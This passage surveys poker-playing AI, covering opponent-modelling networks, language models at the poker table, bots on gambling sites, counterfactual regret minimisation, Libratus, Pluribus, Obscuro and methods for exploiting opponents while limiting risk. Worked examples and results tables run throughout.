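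StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, plays Leduc hold'em. At every decision by either player, it takes 25 numbers as input. Nine describe the cards it can see, the pot and the betting, and one shows whose turn it is. The other 15 are running rates of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised. These rates are calculated overall, for each betting round, and separately for when the opponent is and isn't facing a raise.

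The researchers first trained the network to imitate an equilibrium strategy. It then learned to predict the actions of 50 artificial opponents while the program kept playing that strategy, apart from occasional random moves to provoke unusual responses. In the last stage, the network learned to shift its strategy towards the best response to each opponent. The training pulled it back towards equilibrium when an opponent had little to exploit, but did not do so when the opponent's exploitability was 0.40 or more.

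The test used 12 new opponents, covering six styles of play, each in a milder and a stronger form. The table gives selected results in big blinds per hand. These figures are not comparable with the earlier win rates because Leduc is so different from Texas hold'em.

| Opponent | Exploitability | StratFormer won | Equilibrium won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
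| Calls far too often | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Calls somewhat too often | 0.23 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 a hand over equilibrium play, about a quarter of what perfect responses would have gained. Nearly two thirds of the total came from one opponent that raised far too often. Without that opponent, the average gain falls to 0.04. Seven of the 12 gains were statistically significant, but so were two losses. The larger loss was to the opponent that called somewhat too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against that opponent, which is the costly error in the example of the 100-chip bluff. Against an equilibrium strategy, StratFormer did 0.05 a hand worse than equilibrium play did on the same deals.

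The equilibrium column is close to zero because the researchers built the opponents by altering the equilibrium strategy only where it already mixed several actions. The opponents therefore made only frequency mistakes, from which an equilibrium player gains nothing.

The opponents in *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) play poorly. One folds 95% of the time whatever its cards, another always calls, and a third raises 95% of the time. AlphaExploitem takes as input its own cards, the betting in the current hand and a full record of the earlier hands, including any cards the opponent showed. Its network isn't given a list of statistics to keep. One part summarises each past hand, and a second part combines the summaries into a model of the opponent.

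The program trained by reinforcement learning against three groups of opponents: its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and a set of deliberately flawed players. Reckless play loses to the strong versions, and the program wins more from the flawed players if it works out who it is facing.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the network in Leduc poker and in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards and a single bet. In both, it played the flawed opponents from its training and a set of new ones. They also tested the same network with the record of earlier hands hidden. They report average results in chips per hand, using "chips" and "big blinds" interchangeably.

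| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem, record hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc poker, reading the earlier hands roughly doubled the program's winnings. It helped at least as much against new opponents as against familiar ones, so the program had learned to recognise types of mistake and had not just memorised its training partners. Against an equilibrium strategy, the program lost slightly. In Kuhn poker, it won nearly everything it could from familiar opponents but only about half of what it could have won from new ones.

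All these opponents were programs with built-in mistakes, not people. Nearly all kept the same habits throughout a match. The exception, in Kuhn poker, switched every 50 hands between betting aggressively and never betting. Few people fold 95% of their hands or raise without looking at their cards, and people can notice when a program is exploiting them. Caen and colleagues list tests against people and against opponents who change strategy as future work.

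The size of the game matters as much. Leduc has only 936 distinct situations in which a player might have to act, so the common ones recur many times in a few hundred hands. Texas hold'em has far more, so examples of each are scarce again. Murgoci and colleagues expect a suitable range of flawed players to be harder to write for hold'em too.

### Language models at the table

A language model can read a written record of a match without special training, so it could in principle adapt to an opponent in the same way. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with this in mind, in which ten models available in February 2026 played each other at two-player no-limit hold'em for 900,000 hands in all. Their instructions were to play close to equilibrium by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies.

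Each match consisted of separate sessions of 100 hands. Within a session, a model could read all earlier play, and both players saw each other's cards after every hand, even when someone had folded. Seeing every hand removes one of the main obstacles to modelling an opponent in ordinary poker, but small samples remain a problem because 100 hands provide only a few examples of any particular situation. If an opponent faces a large bet on the last round ten times in a session, the standard error of the observed folding rate is about 16 percentage points.

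A model's winnings in such a tournament depend on both its skill at adapting and its general skill at poker. Researchers could separate the two by hiding the record of earlier hands and measuring the difference, as Murgoci and colleagues did.

Language models' general poker skill still limits how well they can exploit what they know about an opponent. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested three models against GTO Wizard's program, which plays close to equilibrium. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204. In one hand, Opus 4.6 described its cards as a king and a queen when it held a seven and a four, and so missed that it had at least three of a kind.

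Li and colleagues then added a program that identified each situation and gave the model advice written by expert players. Losses fell to 57, 87 and 80 mbb/hand. This shows that models can play much better with help, but it is a weak test of adaptation, because an opponent so close to equilibrium makes few exploitable mistakes.

### Bots on poker sites

Programs also win money from ordinary people online. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (2012), which reproduces an earlier news story, reports that bots were winning tens of thousands of dollars on major sites. PokerStars, one of the largest sites, shut down the bots it identified and confiscated their winnings.

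The best-documented later case is Bot Farm Corporation, a group from Siberia. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that mathematically gifted students developed software that beat human players and made significant profits.

Poker sites still ban bots in large numbers. In October 2026, players reported 2,587 suspicious accounts on the site QQPK, which banned 724 of them for automated play, according to Patrickson's article *AI Poker Bots*, published on a site that earns commissions from poker rooms. The number of bans does not show how much the accounts had won.

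Profits from ordinary players are weak evidence that a bot models its opponents. A bot that plays a fixed equilibrium strategy also profits from their blunders, and it needs no record of how any of them play.

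## Poker programs that play near equilibrium: Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did so at the six-player game in 2019. Libratus relied very little on reading its opponents, and Pluribus not at all, though people often assume that both won this way. Each learned by playing against itself, without any records of human play. Facebook AI (2019), which helped to develop Pluribus, quotes Darren Elias, one of the professionals who played against it. He thought its major strength was its use of mixed strategies, which people also attempt but mostly can't carry out randomly and consistently.

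### Learning from regret

Both programs used versions of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which builds on a simpler method, regret matching. A move's regret is how many more points it would have scored than the move the program made. After each round, the program adds each move's regret to that move's running total. It then chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses all moves with equal probability.

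*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The program throws rock and loses to paper, which scores −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. In the next round, the program therefore throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table follows this example for two rounds and adds a third round. Each set of three numbers is for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

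| Round | Program | Opponent | New regrets | Running totals | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

After three losses, the program plays each move with equal probability. The opponent has thrown each move once, so repeating any single move would have earned 0, three points more than the program scored.

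Regret matching can produce either an exploitative player or an equilibrium one, depending on the opponent it trains against. Neller and Lanctot also run it against a fixed opponent who throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and the program's average strategy approaches the best response, which is always paper. When two copies of the program play each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

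Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state the link between regret and equilibrium precisely in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Suppose the first copy has averaged *A* points a round, and neither copy's average regret exceeds a small amount *ε*. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first copy more than *A* + *ε* a round against the second copy's play, and no fixed strategy for the second copy would have held the first below *A* − *ε*. The first copy's average strategy therefore guarantees at least *A* − *ε*, while the second copy's concedes at most *A* + *ε*. The value of the game lies between these bounds, so each average strategy's exploitability is at most 2*ε*.

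Neller and Lanctot warn that regret matching is risky in live play, because an opponent who knows the method can do the same calculation. After the first round in the table, that opponent could throw rock and gain an average of a third of a point. But the damage shrinks over a long match. Under Zinkevich and colleagues' limit, the average regret after *T* rounds of rock-paper-scissors is at most 2√3/√*T*, or about 0.35 after 100 rounds and 0.035 after 10,000. Poker programs avoid most of the problem by learning in simulated games before the match.

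### From one choice to a whole hand of poker

Researchers represent a hand of poker as a game tree that branches at every deal and every action. A player can't distinguish between points in the tree that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Zinkevich and colleagues group such points into an information set and keep separate regret totals for each set.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would allow the hand to reach that point if the player tried to get there. The regret is called counterfactual because the weight assumes that the player tried to reach that point. A player's regret for the whole game is provably no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at all the information sets. CFR can therefore work on each decision separately and still approach an equilibrium of the whole game if the game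 is two-player and zero-sum.

The bluffing example from the start shows how this works. The pot holds 2 chips, and one player may bet 2 more. Suppose that player has an unbeatable hand a third of the time and always bets it. Otherwise the hand is worthless, and the player can bluff or give up. The opponent sees the same bet with either hand, so both cases belong to one information set. At equilibrium, one in every three bets is a bluff, so the player bluffs with a quarter of the worthless hands.

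At the start of training, both players choose each of their actions equally often. Half the bets are then bluffs, so calling earns an average of 1 chip, while folding earns nothing. The opponent's regret for calling becomes positive, so in the next round the opponent always calls. Bluffs now lose 2 chips each, so the bettor stops bluffing. Calling then loses chips, and the opponent eventually starts to fold.

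| Training round | Worthless hands that bluff | Bets that the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3–4 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 6–8 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 100% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 12 | 38% | 46% |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 50% |

The strategies swing from one extreme to the other, and only their averages approach the equilibrium. Getting close to it takes far more than 12 rounds, because the upper bound on average regret halves only when the number of rounds quadruples.

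Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to two-player limit hold'em. The full game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, so they grouped similar hands to reduce the number to 57 million. Two billion training rounds took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of only 2.2 mbb/hand in the simplified game, but an opponent in the real game can take advantage of every distinction that the simplification removed.

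### How close these programs come to equilibrium

No-limit hold'em needs much more simplification, because it has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the format researchers use. Until about 2016, the leading programs computed a complete strategy for a small version of the game. During a match, they treated each hand and bet as the most similar one in the small version. In 2015, one such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/game, according to Moravčík and colleagues.

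Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, the search procedure that won so heavily against Slumbot and Act1. It is given the exact probability of every action the program might take with every hand, which no real opponent has. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it gives more weight to the hands with which the program often acts that way. On its own turn, it calculates how often the program would fold to each of a set of bets, and how often it would win if the program called and nobody bet again. It then picks the most profitable option.

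The procedure looks only one action ahead. A perfect best response would win at least as much, so the procedure's winnings are a minimum for the program's exploitability. It also tends to bet too early. Against Slumbot, it won 763 mbb/hand when it could bet in every round, but 3,763 when the researchers made it wait until the third. The four competition programs in the test were near equilibrium only within their own simplified games. In the full game, each had an exploitability above 3,000 mbb/hand, which means it could lose far more than it would by folding every hand.

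Most of the weakness came from grouping hands together, but a program that distinguished every hand could still be exploited. Lisý and Bowling also tested one of these, whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb/hand to it when restricted to the same sizes, but won 2,403 mbb/hand when it could use others.

DeepStack, built by Moravčík and colleagues, uses CFR to solve the game from the current situation each time it has to act, rather than storing a complete strategy. It looks a limited distance ahead, and a neural network estimates what each possible hand would be worth beyond that point. The researchers trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations, not on human games. To keep its decisions consistent during a hand, DeepStack tracks how likely it would be to reach the current point with each of its own possible hands and how much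 the opponent could expect to earn with each of theirs. It does not learn an opponent's habits, so it uses the same action probabilities against everyone in the same situation.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. DeepStack won by 492 mbb/game, or 486 after an adjustment for luck. Eleven players completed their full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who developed Libratus, object that these professionals did not specialise in two-player no-limit hold'em.

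Local best response lost to DeepStack by at least 383 mbb/game in each of the four settings that Moravčík and colleagues report, including two with a wide choice of bets. DeepStack did much better than the earlier programs, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show it is unbeatable. The test can miss a weakness. Against the program with few bet sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb/hand when it used only those sizes, although a perfect opponent with the same choices would have won 90 mbb/hand.

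### Libratus

Libratus combined a strategy computed in advance, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, with solving during play. They computed the blueprint with a version of CFR that samples cards and actions instead of working through the whole tree, and that often skips actions that have already proved very bad. The blueprint distinguished every hand in the first two betting rounds. In the last round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that computing the blueprint took about six million processor-core hours.

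Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. From the third betting round, and sometimes sooner, it solved the rest of the hand in more detail, without grouping any cards. It also recalculated whenever the opponent bet an amount it had not considered. For example, it worked out a separate response to a bet of $150, while an earlier program that had prepared for bets of $100 and $200 would have treated the bet as one of those.

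Solving part of a poker hand is difficult because the right play depends on what the players would have done elsewhere in the game. A large bet, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing which hands the opponent would have folded earlier. One shortcut is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. This is a crude opponent model, and someone who plays differently can exploit it.

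Libratus mostly used a safer method. The blueprint estimates how much each of the opponent's possible hands should earn from the current point. The solver then constructs an imaginary game in which the opponent can either accept that amount or play on, and looks for a strategy that makes playing on no more profitable than accepting. If every estimate is accurate to within *Δ*, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2*Δ* above the lowest achievable by changing the strategy only in the re-solved parts of the game.

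Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in poker games small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives the results in mbb/hand.

| Game | No solving during play | Assumes the opponent followed the blueprint | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two betting rounds | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Large, two betting rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three betting rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

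The assumption about the opponent worked best in one game but increased exploitability nearly tenfold in another. The safer method reduced exploitability in all three games. Libratus used both methods. It made the riskier assumption once per hand, when it first reached the third betting round, because doing so often works well in practice and requires less preparation.

In another small game, the opponent could make a bet that the program's advance strategy did not include. Treating it as a similar bet that the strategy did include led to an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/hand, and solving for the actual bet safely reduced this to 119. Nobody can calculate exact exploitability for full no-limit hold'em.

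Solving during play also improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8, the program that won the 2016 computer poker competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/hand, which was not statistically significant. With solving during play, Libratus won by 63 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 28.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four specialists in the two-player game. The four shared a $200,000 prize fund, with larger shares for those who did better against the program. Libratus beat each of them and won by 147 mbb/hand overall, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), a university press release, mistakenly gives this as 14.7 big blinds per game. The release also puts the program's total winnings at just over $1.8 million, which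 is about $15 a hand, or 0.15 of a $100 big blind.

Brown and Sandholm calculate that luck alone would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches. Their calculation assumes that the hands were independent, which isn't strictly true because both sides changed their play during the match, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters.

### What Libratus learned from its opponents

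Libratus changed its play using a module that Brown and Sandholm call the self-improver. Early in a hand, the program treated a bet size missing from its blueprint as the nearest size in it, which left small errors for the professionals to find. Each day, it counted how often the four professionals had used each bet size in the first betting round. It selected three sizes, favouring those that were both common and far from any size in the blueprint. Overnight, it computed responses to them, and in the morning it added the responses that were ready.

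As the professionals searched for weaknesses, Libratus used their bets to choose which parts of its strategy to repair. It found the new responses by equilibrium calculation, so they should work against anyone who makes the same bets.

Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation, Libratus did not do opponent exploitation". The qualification is needed because the self-improver had two forms, one of which they describe as riskier and even exploitative. In the more cautious form, the calculation allowed the opponent to choose between the new bet size and a standard one. In the riskier form, the new size was the only one available, so the calculation assumed that the opponent would use it with every hand worth betting. An opponent who used that size only with strong hands could take advantage of this assumption. To limit the risk, Libratus used the riskier form's responses only if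 the opponent chose that size most of the time.

This is very limited opponent modelling. It concerns how much people bet, and does not estimate how often they bluff or which hands they fold. It is also unclear how much the self-improver added to Libratus's win rate of 147 mbb/hand, because the professionals never played a version without it.

In each hand that reached the solving stage, Libratus also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%. The professionals therefore kept facing slightly different bets, which made the program's play harder to study.

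### Pluribus

Pluribus learned its blueprint for six-player poker by playing against copies of itself, starting with random actions. After each simulated hand, it compared one player's decisions with the alternatives and updated the regrets. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing time. It used about 12,400 core hours, a tiny fraction of what the Libratus blueprint needed.

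With six players, solving to the end of a hand takes too long, so Pluribus usually looks only a limited distance ahead. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to explain why limited lookahead is harder in poker than in chess. Suppose a program chooses its throw first, in secret, and estimates the result by assuming that the opponent will then choose each throw with equal probability. All three throws appear to be worth 0, so the program might throw rock every time, and a real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

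Pluribus guards against this by assuming that, beyond the point where its search stops, every player can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The search then rates an unbalanced strategy poorly, because at least one of these continuations can exploit it. For example, if Pluribus bet only with strong hands, its opponents could switch to the version that folds more often. Before acting, Pluribus works out how it would play every hand it might hold, then looks up the action for its actual cards.

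These four continuations are the same for every opponent. Pluribus keeps no record of its opponents' tendencies, and its strategy stayed fixed throughout the experiments.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. It won 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that the professionals played under aliases, but Pluribus's identity was not disguised. They could therefore study its play over the 12 days, although it did not adapt to theirs.

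A win rate just under two standard errors above zero is good but not overwhelming evidence. Brown and Sandholm report a 2.8% chance of doing at least this well if Pluribus were only breaking even. Their figures already include a correction that removes much of the luck from the cards and the program's own random choices, which reduces the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, the standard error would have been around 75, and 10,000 hands would have been too few to show much.

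A second experiment put one professional at a table with five copies of Pluribus. The copies did not know which opponent was the human, so they could not cooperate deliberately. Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands, and together they lost 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI later added Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player at this form of poker. He lost 5 mbb/game, with a standard error of 10, so his match does not show that Pluribus is better than he is.

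### Why six players remove the guarantee

With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds, and a player can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced at equilibrium, but infinitely many arrangements meet this condition.

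In a game where three players each choose a position on a clock face and try to stay far apart, the positions 12, 4 and 8 form one equilibrium, 1, 5 and 9 form another, and 2, 6 and 10 form a third. If each player prepares for a different equilibrium, they could end up at 12, 5 and 6, with two of them next to each other. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because strategies from different equilibria always form an equilibrium when combined.

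In poker with more than two players, two players can collude against a third, and a weak player's mistakes can benefit one opponent more than another. Finding an equilibrium is also much harder, and CFR no longer guarantees one. Brown and Sandholm therefore chose a practical goal for Pluribus, to beat strong players consistently. Its methods came from work on finding equilibria, but the strategy they produced may not be an equilibrium.

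### The case against exploiting opponents

One reason Brown and Sandholm give for not exploiting opponents is that departing from equilibrium usually exposes the program to exploitation in return, since an opponent can change strategy at any moment. They mention one exception, safe exploitation methods, which limit the possible loss. The risk is greatest against professionals, who look for such openings. Brown and Sandholm also suggest that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II because those programs' training did not guarantee an equilibrium.

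Their other reason is that, outside small games, existing methods need too many hands to compete with people's ability to adapt. This fits the earlier example of the 100-chip bluff, in which a program needed about 190 observations to reliably detect an opponent who folds 60% of the time. In the main Pluribus experiment, each professional played about 3,800 hands on average. If that situation came up once every 50 hands, each of them would have faced it about 77 times.

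The argument from sample size is weaker for Libratus, which played an average of 30,000 hands against each professional. It would have seen the same situation about 600 times, enough to detect a fairly large bias. But professionals may have few biases that large, and they could have changed their play once the program began to respond.

Libratus and Pluribus showed that a program can beat professionals without modelling them, but neither match tested whether exploitation would have won more. To find out, researchers would have to run the same program with and without an opponent model against the same players. Exploitation can win much more against weak opponents, as Ganzfried and Sandholm's matches showed.

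### The same choice in a newer game

Obscuro, a more recent program, also calculates near-equilibrium play instead of studying its opponent. It plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) explain in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that players have to gather information, bluff and vary their moves, much as in poker.

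Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. Before each move, it picks at most a few hundred of them at random, with equal probability. It builds a game tree from these positions and from its calculations on the previous move, then uses a form of CFR to approximate an equilibrium. It alternates between improving the strategy and extending the tree until time runs out. A conventional chess engine, Stockfish 14, estimates the value of positions at the edge of the tree.

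In 2024, Obscuro beat the world's top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. The match took place over two days, so the player could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro also played 100 games against people with a wide range of ratings and lost three. It ran on consumer hardware.

Obscuro's play only approximates equilibrium. To keep the calculation manageable, it ignores some positions that could matter in theory, such as those that each player knows the other has ruled out. It also deliberately limits its randomness, choosing among at most three moves and often playing just one. With this restriction, it scored 70% against a version that mixed more freely, but neither program learns from the other's habits. A person who studied many games might be able to exploit the reduced variety, and the top player had little chance to test this in 20 games.

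Obscuro gives every position the same chance of entering its sample, even those that a sensible opponent would be unlikely to reach. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that choosing positions according to a model of the opponent's behaviour could make the program stronger and help it handle larger games.

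## Exploiting an opponent while limiting the risk

Brown and Sandholm argued against exploitation but made an exception for methods that limit how much the program can lose. These methods let a program depart from equilibrium but restrict how far, so that its losses stay within the limit even if its model of the opponent is wrong. How well they work depends on how much the program can gain for a given amount of risk.

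### The price of a small edge

Against the player who throws rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, a program that plays paper on a random fifth of the rounds and chooses uniformly on the rest earns an average of 0.02 points a round. It risks losing an average of 0.20 points a round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors. The program can double its profit at the same risk by keeping rock at a third and taking all the extra probability for paper from scissors, the worst move against this player.

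| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 47% | 27% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 33% | 53% | 13% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Playing rock protects the program if the opponent switches to scissors. Raising the profit from 0.067 to the full 0.10 triples the risk.

This kind of improvement is impossible in matching pennies because the game has only two moves. Suppose a program predicts that its opponent will always show heads, and bets on heads with probability (1 + *λ*)/2, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. If the prediction is right, the program earns *λ*, which is 1 − *λ* less than the best response would earn. If the opponent always shows tails instead, the program loses *λ* and falls 1 + *λ* short of the best response. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for every *λ*, and *Safe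 Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can improve on this trade-off.

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed setting a limit *ε* on exploitability and choosing, from the strategies within that limit, the one that earns the most against the opponent model. The third row of the table shows this strategy for a limit of 0.20. Finding such a strategy is easy in rock-paper-scissors but impractical in games of even moderate size.

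### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes a way to exploit a poker opponent while limiting the risk. The program assumes that in each hand, the opponent follows a model of their play with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play anything, including the most damaging reply. It then calculates an equilibrium of this modified game, and its own strategy in that equilibrium is called a restricted Nash response. When *p* is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model.

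Against the player who favours rock, a strategy's score in the modified game is *p* times its gain minus (1 − *p*) times its exploitability. At *p* = 0.9, playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time scores 0.9 × 0.067 − 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.027. Uniform play scores 0 and always playing paper scores −0.01. The program should play uniformly when *p* is below about 0.83, use the mixture when *p* is between about 0.83 and 0.95, and always play paper above that. An edge this small is therefore worth pursuing only if the program is very confident in its model.

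Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any strategy with the same or lower exploitability. A strategy that earned more without being more exploitable would do better in the hands where the opponent follows the model and could guarantee at least as much in the others. It would then score higher in the modified game, but the restricted response is already the program's best choice there. By varying *p*, researchers can trace how much extra profit each increase in risk allows.

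The team tested the method in two-player limit hold'em. They recorded seven programs, typically for five million hands each, and calculated a best response to each program in a simplified version of the game. They also calculated restricted responses, choosing *p* so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/game in the simplified game. The table gives results in mbb/game for four of the seven programs. The averages cover all seven and a program close to equilibrium.

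| Target | Equilibrium program against target | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best response to A60 won 2,170 from it but lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response won 582 from A60, six times what the equilibrium program won from it, and did reasonably well against the others. The equilibrium program averaged 56 overall, so the restricted response gained a lot against A60 while giving up little against the other programs.

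A program may not know which opponent it faces. Johanson and colleagues therefore had a program choose among four restricted responses based on its results during 1,000-hand matches. Against two unfamiliar programs, it won more than the equilibrium program did. The same method did poorly when it chose among best responses instead. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes how to extend the approach to games with more players by giving each opponent a separate probability of following its model.

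### Spending only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still earn less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a program can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game on average over the whole match. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured in 2011 that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

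The method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that cost the opponent something against equilibrium play. The program starts with a budget of zero and adds the expected value of each gift. It may then play a strategy whose exploitability is no larger than the budget. After each round, it updates the budget:

new budget = old budget + expected payoff − value of the game.

The expected payoff is based on the opponent's actual move and averaged over the program's own random choices. Since the program never risks more than its budget, the budget can't fall below zero, and the program's average total payoff is at least what equilibrium play guarantees.

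Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because its only equilibrium strategy is uniform play, against which every throw earns an average of 0. The budget therefore never grows. No other method of exploitation can be fully safe in this game either. Suppose a program plays uniformly until a certain round and then favours paper. An opponent who knows this can throw scissors in that round and play uniformly in all the others. The opponent then wins on average in that round and breaks even on average in the rest, so the program's average total for the match is below 0.

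The variant with an inferior pair of scissors does have a gift. An opponent who throws the inferior pair loses an average of a third of a point against equilibrium play. This gives the program enough budget to play rock with probability one third and paper with probability two thirds for one round, a strategy with an exploitability of a third. If the opponent responds with ordinary scissors, the program loses an average of a third and its budget returns to zero. If the opponent throws rock, the program gains an average of two thirds and its budget rises to 1, which is enough to play paper with certainty for one round.

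Poker has gifts because players can make expected-value mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand. Frequency mistakes, such as calling too often in the earlier bluffing example, lose nothing against equilibrium play, so they are not gifts. A fully safe program can't exploit frequency mistakes until the opponent has given it a gift.

A program that risked its actual winnings would not be safe, because some of them come from luck. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors chooses uniformly at random in the first round. If it wins, it bets the point by playing paper in the second round, and otherwise it chooses the same way again. An opponent who knows this rule can win the point back by throwing scissors.

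| First round | Chance | Average result of second round | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program wins | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Tie | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Program loses | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

The program loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds because it gives back what it wins by luck but cannot recover what it loses by luck. Similarly, a run of good cards in poker could give a program chips to risk even though its opponent has made no mistake.

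### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need an exact equilibrium strategy, which programs for large poker games don't have. Jeary and Turrini replaced the value of the game with the lowest average result that the program's original strategy could get against any opponent. Anything above that minimum becomes the program's budget, and its average over a match is guaranteed not to fall below the minimum.

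The experiments used Kuhn poker with six cards instead of three. One starting strategy was close to equilibrium, and rougher ones came from solving versions with fewer cards and applying the results to the full game. Each program played 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands, always in the first position, which is a disadvantage. The table gives average payoffs per hand, in units of each player's opening stake. The exploiting program uses up its budget as it plays. The opponent that changes strategy plays randomly for the first 100 hands, then switches to a best response to the program's strategy.

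| Starting strategy | Guaranteed minimum | Opponent | Without exploitation | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near equilibrium | −0.061 | Random | 0.141 | 0.270 |
| Near equilibrium | −0.061 | Changes after 100 hands | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Near equilibrium | −0.061 | Near equilibrium | −0.061 | −0.061 |
| From three-card game | −0.098 | Random | 0.036 | 0.481 |
| From three-card game | −0.098 | Changes after 100 hands | −0.085 | −0.047 |
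| From three-card game | −0.098 | Near equilibrium | −0.071 | −0.062 |

The rougher strategy ended up winning more from the random opponent, probably in part because its weaker guarantee allowed it to take more risk. It had room to take risks even against a near-equilibrium opponent, because its average against that opponent without exploitation was −0.071, above its guaranteed minimum of −0.098.

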